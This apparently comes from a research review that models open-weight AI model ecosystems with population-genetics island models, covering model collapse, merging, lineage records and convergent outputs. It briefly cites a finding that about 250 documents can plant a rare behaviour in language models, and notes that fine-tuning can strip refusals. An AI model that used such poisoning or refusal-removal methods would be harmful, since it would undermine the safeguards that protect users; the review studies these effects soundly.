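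Neural networks followed the formula less closely. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits, trained a fresh copy on the images it produced, and repeated this for fifteen generations. Each digit came in three stroke thicknesses, which made thirty kinds of image. By the end only one kind was left. With about 10% real images in every generation, all thirty survived, whereas the simulation needed only about 5% real examples to keep 95% of its diversity. The image generator favoured its own most common outputs, so it lost rare ones faster than it would have by chance alone. Two networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts.

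The rule of ten examples is also a poor guide to what happens to any particular rare item. As with rare words in Riis's model, a batch of 10,000 real examples can easily miss an item that occurs, on average, once in 10,000. Gilestro points out that models acquire rare behaviours in a similar way. In one set of experiments, about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on twenty times as much data.

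### Lossy copying

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) tested the drift prediction on words. Le trained a simple model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The next model trained on text that the first one generated, mixed with some fresh text from the book, and so on for twelve generations. Le then counted the remaining rare words, defined as those outside the book's 1,000 most common. A second experiment used OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, for ten generations on Wikipedia text.

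| Fresh text in each generation | Rare words left, simple model | Drift prediction for the simple model | Rare words left, OPT-125m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 86% | 89% |

For the simple model, the drift prediction was within 3 percentage points of the outcome in every generation, and results with *Moby-Dick* were similar. Le based the prediction only on the word frequencies, the size of the training text and the share of fresh text, without fitting anything to the outcome. Of these experiments, this one shows the most precise agreement between drift theory and a line of language models, though its model is far simpler than those people download.

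Le's results also show how much the choice of measure matters. With 10% fresh text, each generation received about 3,000 fresh words. By Gilestro's formula, that many migrants should preserve more than 99.9% of the chance that two randomly drawn words differ, yet half of the rare words disappeared. Both can be true because this usual measure of diversity depends mostly on common variants. A population of AI models could score highly on it while losing a rare behaviour that a few people depend on.

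Without fresh text, OPT-125m kept 59% of its rare words, far more than the 33% that drift alone predicts. Le fine-tuned every generation from the original pretrained weights, which probably restored words that the copied text had lost. The base model is therefore like a seed bank, as long as people return to it instead of fine-tuning the latest derivative.

Copying can also spread information that is no longer true. Le combines loss and change in one formula for the share of facts that a line of models eventually gets right:

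q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)).

Here φ is the chance that the fresh data supply a fact, σ is the chance that copying preserves it, and u is the chance that the fact changes in a generation. If φ = 0.4 and σ = 0.8, the formula predicts that models get 77% of the facts right when u = 0 and 70% when u = 0.1. In tests with 2,000 invented facts, it predicted accuracy on less common facts to within 3 percentage points on average. Models that inherited their parent's weights retained more facts when the facts stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed.

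Le also varied selection by filtering the generated text before the next model trained on it. The simple model received no fresh text in these runs. Keeping a random half of the generated text left 20% of the rare words. As expected, fewer rare words survived (2%) when the filter kept text that was likely by the standard of a separate sample from the book, and more survived (56%) when it favoured text with rare words. But keeping the text to which the model itself gave the highest probability left 24%, slightly more than a random choice. Models trained on text selected for rare words also became worse at predicting real text than models trained on a random half.

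The supply of migrants may depend on the models. Le argues that people who can ask a model have less reason to find things out for themselves, and so write less of the fresh text that later models need. The island model doesn't include this feedback because its migration rate is fixed.

### Several models that pool their output

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) retrained groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models on their own output for ten rounds. After every round, they pooled the text from all the models in a group, shuffled it and divided it equally among them. Every group had the same total amount of text, so each model in a group of 16 received a sixteenth of what the single model received. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better.

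The single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly, while the group of sixteen started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four had the lowest perplexity with both OPT-125m and GPT-2. The best number of models rose with the number of rounds, and kept rising when the researchers extended the OPT-125m runs to twenty rounds. With larger models (about 350 million parameters), the best number over ten rounds was sixteen. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text helped the single model most but hardly changed the best number of models.

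In terms of the island model, Hodel and West varied the number of communities and held migration at its maximum. With complete mixing and no selection, dividing a fixed population into more communities would make no difference, because drift depends only on the total size. The benefit of having more models must therefore come from something the neutral island model leaves out. Hodel and West suggest that a model learns more from another model's text than from its own, and that once the text has become poor, training on less of it does less harm. The first explanation fits their finding that a pair of models from different families did better than a pair from the same family with otherwise identical training.

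Perplexity measures accuracy, so these results do not show whether the models' behaviour stayed different. The spread of perplexity scores across texts is a slightly better measure of variety. It was wider in groups with more models, but it narrowed over the ten rounds in every group. It also narrowed for the single model, which exchanged nothing, so mixing cannot be the only cause.

### Merging in every generation

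Gilestro's largest experiment followed three lines of language models for six generations, all starting from the same model with 1.5 billion parameters. In each generation, Gilestro trained every line on one new skill, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to, and on some examples of its earlier skills. The lines learned the same six skills in different orders. They could also merge by averaging the weights of their add-on modules. Gilestro ran the experiment with three random seeds for each merging rule.

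| Merging rule | Average accuracy on the six skills at the end |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.79 |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.79 |
| Always merge with the line's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with a current model from another line | 0.27 |

Models that always merged did about as well as those that never merged for the first three generations, but then their accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Optional merging gave an early lead, 0.68 against 0.60, because other lines had skills that a model still lacked. The lead disappeared as every line learned all the skills. By the last generation, the lines with optional merging rejected every merge.

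Conflicting answer formats made merging more harmful. One dataset required "yes" or "no" for two-choice questions, while another required "1" or "2". A merged model cannot follow both conventions for the same kind of question. But the conflict did not determine when accuracy collapsed. Gilestro taught the two conflicting skills to some lines in the first two generations and to others in the last two. Accuracy collapsed in lines that always merged under both schedules. In those scheduled to learn the conflicting skills last, the collapse began in the fourth generation, before the conflict was introduced. The cause could be the length of training or the number of skills in each module, which increased together.

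Separate tests compared conflict with divergence, the distance that two models have moved apart in training. Gilestro trained pairs of small image classifiers and matched up their internal units before averaging them. Two networks that learned the same task from different starting points then merged with almost no loss. When the networks learned contradictory labels for the same images, matching the units barely helped, and accuracy fell from 97% to 3% as the share of contradictory labels rose. Training two networks on different classes for up to 6.4 times as long as their shared base did not harm the merge. Each network scored about 50% alone because it had forgotten the other's classes, but their average scored 95.5%.

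Language models gave similar results. Gilestro taught pairs of them opposite conventions for ambiguous requests, such as a request to sort a list that doesn't specify the direction. At full conflict, the merged models scored between 0.02 and 0.16 on these requests, compared with 0.23 to 0.25 for their parents. Models trained for longer on unrelated tasks merged better. Across 39 pairs, the rate at which two models disagreed before merging had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the damage from merging, whereas the similarity of their weight changes had almost no correlation with it (0.03).

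Merging a model that refuses with one that answers could likewise produce a model that does neither well, even if their weights are very similar. Communities that exchange models by merging could therefore lose both variants, which cannot happen in the island model without mutation.

These tests are better evidence about skill than about behavioural variety. All three lines were meant to learn the same six skills, so three identical models could have scored perfectly. The accuracies of 0.27 and 0.80 therefore do not show whether the lines had become alike or stayed different. The rules also governed whether and with whom models merged, and did not raise the rate of exchange in steps.

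Gilestro included diversity in a simulation of 60 agents searching for a good combination of twelve traits. Selection that protected unusual agents helped the population find better combinations, and removing it reduced diversity fastest. When Gilestro scored agents only on how well they agreed with the rest, the population settled on a wrong answer. That resembles lock-in under a preference for popularity, though rewarding agreement makes this result almost inevitable.

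Some developers breed populations of models by merging them repeatedly. Gilestro cites *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which found that such a population stops improving as its members grow alike. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that preserves separate niches. In such a method, the developer's scoring rule gives rare specialists an advantage. On a model hub, users' choices would have to create a similar advantage.

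### Islands in program search

Systems that use a language model to search for better computer programs often keep the programs in separate collections called islands. The language model rewrites or combines the better programs, the system scores the results, and programs or ideas sometimes pass from one island to another. The variants are programs instead of models, but researchers can directly change the rules of exchange between islands.

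Li and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs*, searched for programs that calculate useful new columns from tables of data. Each of their five islands specialised in one kind of calculation, such as ratios or trends over time. An island received material from another only when its own progress stalled. They then tested versions of the system with parts removed or changed on 29 datasets. Performance fell most when they put all the programs in a single pool, and fell less when they cut off exchange between the islands. Choosing the source island at random was worse than exchanging at fixed intervals. Using a single pool removed specialisation as well as separation, so the lack of separation may not explain the whole loss.

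Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, come closest to varying migration by degrees. Their system prompts a language model to improve on two existing programs. On a combinatorics problem, they raised the chance that the two programs came from different islands, starting at 0. Results improved steadily up to 0.5, the highest value they tried. Even at 0 the islands were not fully isolated, because every two hours the system cleared the worst half of them and restarted those with the best programs from the rest.

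The system also sorted the programs, so this result does not show that islands can mix freely and remain different. It compared the partial solutions that each program produced step by step, and put every new program on the island whose members behaved most like it. The sorted islands were more uniform inside and more different from one another than those of FunSearch, an older system that returns new programs to their parents' island. In this respect they were much like communities with a higher FST. Results were clearly worse without the initial sorting, even with a mixing rate of 0.5. Communities of AI users would behave like this only if each new model went mainly to people who already used similar ones.

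Which islands exchange programs can matter as much as how much they exchange. In *TIDE* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), islands with similar programs copied each other's best program directly. Dissimilar islands shared only a description of the idea behind it, which each could apply in its own way. When random migration replaced this rule, routes through 50 cities went from 4.8% to 8.0% longer than the shortest possible. For 200 cities, the difference was less than 0.1 percentage points. *TIDE* reports no comparison with isolated islands.

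The best number of islands also depends on the problem. *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes a system that copies the best programs around a ring of islands and adds an island when progress stalls. When the number was fixed, two islands did better than five at packing circles into a square (2.619 against 2.589) but worse at filtering a noisy signal (0.55 against 0.61). Adding islands during the run beat both fixed numbers. The comparison between two and five is weak evidence because each setting had only three runs and the signal results varied a lot.

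All these systems apply the same scoring rule on every island, which corresponds to everyone having the same preference. They also create new variants constantly, and the researchers mainly care about the best program found. The results therefore give some support to Wright's original argument that divided populations explore more combinations than undivided ones, but they provide little evidence about how long two existing variants would stay in use.

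### The missing experiment

The island model's best-supported prediction is that a few migrants maintain diversity against drift, though the migrants in that case were training examples. Le's filters changed the kind of selection while migration stayed the same, and Zhang and Lu changed the rate of exchange under one kind of selection. None of the experiments tested the thresholds for local preferences, for rarity or for popularity, or whether more copying makes one variant take over sooner when no variant is preferred.

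To test them, researchers would need several communities of fine-tuned models and control over both copying and selection. Suppose there are 30 communities of 10 copies each. Half start with a model that answers some harmless class of requests, and half with a model from the same base that declines them. The formulas from earlier sections give these rough predictions for two rates of copying.

| How users choose | 0.3 migrants per community per generation (m = 3%) | 3 migrants per community per generation (m = 30%) |
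|---|---|---|
| No preference | Both variants last about 1,100 generations | About 490 generations |
| They favour whichever is rarer locally (s = 0.1, x* = 0.5) | About 2,050 generations | About 8,000 generations |
| Half the communities prefer answering (s = 0.1) and half prefer declining (s = 0.5) | Both variants persist | Declining takes over |
| Half of new users adopt the local majority among three others (b = 1) | Communities keep different majorities | One variant takes over |

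A tenfold increase in copying should cut the survival time by more than half when users have no preference, but roughly quadruple it when they favour the locally rarer variant. The last two rows ignore drift, which would make the thresholds less sharp in such small communities. The equations are also inexact when selection and copying are this strong, so researchers should simulate the design before committing to exact predictions.

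An experiment could stop after 500 generations instead of 8,000. With three migrants per generation, about a third of populations whose users have no preference should still have both variants by then, compared with more than nine in ten where users favour the rarer one. Each run would involve 150,000 choices, which is too many for most studies with human volunteers, but language models could make the choices in a first version.

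If researchers programmed every choice and copied the files exactly, they would only be simulating the island model again. To avoid this, the people or language models choosing between variants would have to judge real answers. Researchers could still influence their choices indirectly. Showing download counts from the local community, as in the Music Lab experiment, might favour the common variant. Rewarding teams for running two models that fail on different inputs might favour the rare one, and giving communities different tasks would create local preferences. Before running the experiment with migration, researchers could measure how a variant's growth depends on its share in one isolated community and use this to predict the results.

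Some runs should also let communities fine-tune or merge the models they import, since the island model includes neither. Researchers would need to test the models on fresh requests in every generation, because fine-tuning can unintentionally make a model answer requests it used to refuse. They would then record diversity within each community and in total, since none of the experiments with several language models has tracked the two together over time.

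## What do records of open-weight models show?

Public records show that fine-tuned models change quickly, often in the same direction, and that most of them derive from a few base models. The records don't show how fast behavioural variants move between communities, because hubs record what developers write about a model rather than how it behaves or who runs it. Different models give very similar answers in tests of behaviour, but shared ancestors or training data would make their answers similar even if their users never copied from one another.

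### Labels that change in one direction

Laufer and colleagues treated the metadata of 1.86 million Hugging Face models as the models' DNA. This metadata is a short structured text that usually includes a model's licence, task and languages, and sometimes its parent. To compare two models, the researchers counted the terms in each text, weighted rare terms more heavily, and calculated how closely the weighted counts matched. They found the same broad pattern of family resemblance when they used two other measures and when they compared the models' documentation pages.

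Siblings were more like each other than like their parent, and some of this similarity may come from software. About 30% of derivatives have documentation that includes the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", and Laufer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning tools insert them. A tool that fills in the same fields for every model would make siblings' documentation similar even if the models behaved differently.

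Licences show the direction of change most clearly. In 320,065 parent–child pairs, 15% of the children had a different licence from their parent. An ordering of the twenty most common licences, chosen so that as many of these changes as possible ran from earlier to later, fitted 84% of them. Changes in random directions would fit any ordering only about half the time. Restrictive licences, such as Google's Gemma licence, tended to change to permissive ones, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Some of these changes may breach the original terms, since the Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement.

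Fine-tuned models also listed fewer languages than their parents, and the changes were mostly towards English. Over 75% of the models that list any language include English, while Chinese, the second most common, appears in 4.4%.

Neither trend is good evidence about behaviour. A developer can change a licence without changing the weights, and a model that lists only English may still answer in its parent's other languages. Conversely, a model can stop refusing harmful requests without any change to its metadata. The licence figures do show that some traits would be poor markers of migration. If 15% of models change licence at each step, nearly half of all lines of descent will have changed licence at least once after four steps. When two communities have similar licences, shared habits could explain the similarity as easily as copying could.

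### How the ability to read images spread

An ability is closer to a behavioural variant than a licence is. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used each model's task label on Hugging Face to track the ability to handle images as well as text through what appears to be the same collection of models.

| Parent's label | How the child was made | Recorded links | Children labelled as image-and-text |
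|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Fine-tuning | 22,928 | 50 (0.218%) |
| Text | Merging | 11,594 | 12 (0.104%) |
| Text | Quantization | 10,487 | 14 (0.133%) |
| Image-and-text | Fine-tuning | 1,526 | 1,005 (65.9%) |

Of the 1,063 fine-tuned models with the image-and-text label, 94.5% had a parent with the same label and only 4.7% had a text parent. The rate at which text models gained the label briefly rose to 0.94% in November 2024, then fell back almost to zero.

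Even 0.218% may be too high. Quantization compresses a model and cannot add the ability to read images, so the table's 14 cases among quantized models are probably labelling errors. If such errors are as common among fine-tuned models, they would account for more than half of the 50 cases in that group.

Models lose the label through fine-tuning much more easily than they gain it, and about a third of the children of image-and-text models lack it. If both kinds of model attracted equal numbers of fine-tunes, these rates alone would make the image-and-text share settle at 0.218/(0.218 + 34.1), or about 0.6%, according to the formula for directed fine-tuning in an earlier section. In the major model families, however, the ability spread rapidly in 2024 and 2025. Cebrian attributes this to new models that had the ability from the start and then attracted many fine-tunes. About 60% of image-and-text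 models have no recorded parent, which fits this explanation, though some of them may be derivatives whose developers never named one.

Experiments by Cao and colleagues showed that refusal changes easily. Gaining the ability to read images is much harder because it requires an extra component and suitable training data. A mutation rate measured for one trait therefore can't be used to predict the rate for another.

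Cebrian found that a few parents at first accounted for most of the links between image-and-text parents and children, and that the links were later spread over more parents. This resembles the founder effect in biology, in which a new population descends from a few individuals and inherits whatever traits they happened to have. Cebrian measured the spread with the effective number of parents, calculated in the same way as the effective number of variants.

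The shares reported for individual parents need more caution. Donut, a document-reading model from the Korean company Naver, comes first with 28.2% of the links, and the top three parents together have 48.9%. However, the table's counts and percentages imply a total of about 1,480 links, but the text gives 1,005. The shares of the fifteen listed parents also add up to exactly 100%, so they seem to be shares of those parents' links rather than all links. If so, each parent's true share in that sample is smaller, unless no other model had any links to children of this kind.

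### Which base models have the descendants

The model family most used as a base for new derivatives has changed more than once. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted each model's new derivatives every month, excluding compressed copies for local use and derivatives with five downloads or fewer. European models, mainly from the French company Mistral, accounted for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 but only 4% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Over the same two years, the share of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% to 69%.

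The 69% may overstate Qwen's usual lead, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand also describe a steadier pattern from May 2025 to March 2026, with Qwen at 40% or more and Meta and Google at about 10% each. In the February figures, two new derivatives picked at random had about an even chance of coming from the same family.

In August 2026, Hugging Face published newer totals, which Constellation Research reports as 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta's models. New Qwen derivatives appeared at a rate of 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of the year. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, so even a simple count can vary by a factor of two between sources.

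The results also depend on whether one counts derivatives or use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traced the use of open models over Hugging Face's whole recorded history and found that market concentration fell steeply, especially in early 2024. In February 2026, by Lambert and Brand's count, people downloaded Qwen models 154 million times, more than twice as often as the models of the next eight developers combined. But a month earlier, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the largest shares of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, at 31% and 27%.

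A base family is not the same as a behavioural variant, because a single base can have both refusing and answering derivatives, and two families from different companies may refuse the same requests. Concentration on a few bases matters mainly because derivatives start with the traits of their base. If most communities build on Qwen, any Qwen trait that fine-tuning rarely changes will be common across communities, whatever they later copy from one another.

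### Similar answers from different models

The best-known evidence on behaviour concerns open-ended questions, which have many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such questions, selected from real conversations, to more than 70 open and closed models. They collected 50 answers per question from each model, using settings that encourage variety. They then used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists.

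Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81%. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models produced two main groups of answers, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. Some models used the same phrases. In 79% of cases, a single model's 50 answers to one question had an average similarity above 80%.

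Randomly paired answers scored only 10% to 20%, but most of those pairs were answers to different questions. Two descriptions of the same phone case will resemble each other whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs are no substitute for a proper baseline, such as answers from different people to the same question. The scores therefore show that models' answers are close in meaning, but not how much of that closeness comes from answering the same question.

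Jiang and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they mention shared training data and text generated by other models as possible causes. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, traced some of the similarity to base models. They first tested two series of models at successive stages of training. Answers were already very similar after the first stage, in which a model learns from examples to follow instructions, and later stages made them only slightly more similar.

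They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors were about the five test topics. The model still favoured particular images for four of the topics, a preference it must have acquired before fine-tuning. Adding one example with the most common image for a topic raised that image's share to between 48% and 92% of answers. One example with an unlikely image, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, but five to seven copies were enough to teach the model that image.

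Fortier and colleagues also tested three base models without fine-tuning. The models produced varied metaphors from a simple prompt but became repetitive when the prompt began like a chatbot's reply. These were the most common images with the second prompt.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
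| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |

The study covered one task and five topics, and it did not examine the data used to train the base models. Its results might not carry over to a trait such as refusal, which ordinary fine-tuning can change a great deal. But they suggest that fine-tuning produces some variants much more easily than others, and that the base model partly determines which ones.

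### Why similarity does not reveal copying

Meta, the Allen Institute for AI and Alibaba trained the three base models in the table separately. If three communities each adopted one of these models and never exchanged anything, all three would still tend to describe language as a bridge. An observer who took similar behaviour as a sign of migration would wrongly conclude that the communities had copied from one another.

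Shared ancestry has the same effect. Communities that all start from Qwen will behave alike at first, and will stay alike until fine-tuning or drift changes the traits they inherited. Shared preferences can also lead separate communities to the same behaviour.

Biologists have long faced this problem with FST. The island model's formula, FST = 1/(1 + 2M), rearranges to

M = (1/FST − 1)/2,

so it is tempting to measure FST and read off the number of migrants. In 1999 the biologists Michael Whitlock and David McCauley warned against doing this, because real populations rarely meet the assumptions behind the formula. It requires, among other things, that migration and drift have had time to balance and that selection has no effect. The errors can be enormous, as some examples with invented numbers show.

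| Situation | True M | FST | M from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities of 10,000 copies, one year after starting with the same mixture | 0 | 0.005 | 96 |
| The same with 1,000 copies each | 0 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Communities of 100 copies that fine-tune in the same direction | 0 | 0.17 | 2.5 |
| Two communities of 10,000 copies with opposite preferences | 200 | 0.30 | 1.1 |

In the first two rows, communities replace their copies weekly and have had only 52 generations to drift apart. FST is 1 − (1 − 1/K)⁵², which is small because the communities are large, not because they copy from one another. This may often be the case for open models if a new base model regularly resets the population. The third row uses the earlier example of directed fine-tuning, and the last uses the earlier pair of communities with opposite preferences, which stay different even though each takes 2% of its copies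 from the other every generation.

When FST is low, a small measurement error also greatly changes the estimated number of migrants. An FST of 0.01 implies about 50 migrants per generation, while an FST of 0.02 implies about 25. Even a correct value of M gives only the product of m and K, so researchers would still need to know the size of the communities (K) to find the rate of copying (m).

### Recovering missing parents

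Records of where models came from are incomplete. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their parent models. They showed that the weights preserve much of this information. In a family of 21 models, the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of fine-tuning steps between them. To work out which of two related models came first, they counted extreme weights, which become more common during a base model's initial training and usually rarer during fine-tuning.

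In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) infer which model another was fine-tuned from without access to the weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to its training examples, and models derived from it inherit this change. By comparing these probabilities, the researchers identified the correct parent for 74% of the models in 25 small family trees. Guessing would have identified at most 17%.

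Those trees were much easier to reconstruct than real ones because each had only seven or nine models, none were missing, and the researchers knew the base model and the tasks. Reaching 74% also required access to the actual training examples. If errors were independent, three successive links would all be right only about 41% of the time. Neither method covers merged models, which have several parents.

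Some developers may also hide or misstate a model's parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for disputes over parentage. The test checks whether the differences between two models' weights match the differences in what they have learned. It can help settle a claim about one pair of models, but it requires the weights of both.

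Even a complete family tree would omit much of the migration. When a community installs an outside model without modifying it, no new model appears in the tree. And when someone in one community fine-tunes a model from another, the tree shows the new model but not how many people used it.

### How to fit the island model

No one appears to have published a fit of the island model to open-weight derivatives. To do so, researchers would need to measure each part of the island model separately.

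| Quantity | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Give every model the same requests and classify its answers | Many models fall between two categories |
| Share of each variant, x | Count running copies in each community at regular intervals | Local use leaves no public record |
| Rate of copying, m | Record where each newly installed model came from | Hubs do not record which community a user belongs to |
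| Rate of change by fine-tuning | Test parents and children on the same requests | Most parents are unknown |
| Selection, S(x) | Compare each variant's growth with its share | New releases grow for other reasons |

Testing the common variants would take fairly little work. Hugging Face (2026) reports more than 2 million public models, but based on the share that Kahana and colleagues found, about 30 account for 95% of downloads. Rare variants are more likely to be among the little-used models, so researchers would also need a random sample of those.

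Use is harder to measure, because download counts are a poor proxy for the number of running copies. Lambert and Brand add that automated software tests can download a small model repeatedly without anyone using it, though they argue that downloads still follow the same broad trends as other measures of use. However, DeepSeek and Xiaomi lead on OpenRouter, which shows that the ranking of model families can depend on the data source. The apparent share of a behavioural variant could depend on the source too.

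A practical study could therefore start with a few dozen companies or research groups that agree to log which models they install, when they install them, how many copies they run and where each model came from. These groups would not be a random sample of users, but their logs would contain all the quantities in the table except the models' behaviour, which researchers could test themselves.

With such records, researchers could estimate selection from changes in the logarithm of a variant's odds, ln[x/(1 − x)]. Once corrected for migration and fine-tuning, the average change per generation equals the variant's current advantage. If this change is plotted against x, a constant preference gives a flat line at height s. A preference for rarity gives a falling line that crosses zero at x*, and a preference for popularity gives a rising line. If communities have different preferences, each will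 have a line at a different height.

Lambert and Brand's figures can be used for a rough test if Qwen is treated as one variant and all other families as its rival. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% to 69% in about 109 weeks, which increased its log-odds by 5.4, or about 0.05 per week. A constant preference of s = 0.05 with weekly replacement would produce the same rise. Fortune (2026) describes a cycle in which a widely used family attracts more derivatives, which attract more users. If this cycle had increased Qwen's advantage as it became common, its log-odds should have risen faster over time. Instead, they rose by at least 0.06 per week until May 2025 and by no more than about 0.03 per week after that. Three data points cannot rule out a popularity effect, especially since both Qwen and its competitors released new models during this period. The figures are also shares of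 uploaded files, not of running copies.

A proper study would need many more observations. In a community of 100 copies with equal shares of two variants, drift changes the log-odds by about 0.2 in a typical generation. Suppose researchers follow 50 such communities weekly for a year, and one variant's share typically differs between them by 20 percentage points. They could detect a slope of about 0.04 or more, which is enough to easily detect a preference for popularity with b = 0.24 but not a preference for rarity with s = 0.01. With 10,000 copies per community, drift in the log-odds is a tenth as large, and they could detect slopes down to about 0.004.

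Errors in measuring a variant's share are more misleading. If a survey overstates the share one month, the next survey will probably give a lower figure, so the variant will seem to shrink just after it seemed common. The same pattern would appear if rare variants had an advantage. Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing two separate samples each month and using one to measure the variant's share and the other to measure its growth.

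They would also need to record variants that disappear. Laufer and colleagues used a snapshot of available models, which leaves out models that their owners had already deleted. A study of only surviving models would underestimate how often variants die out, which is one of the main things the island model is meant to predict.
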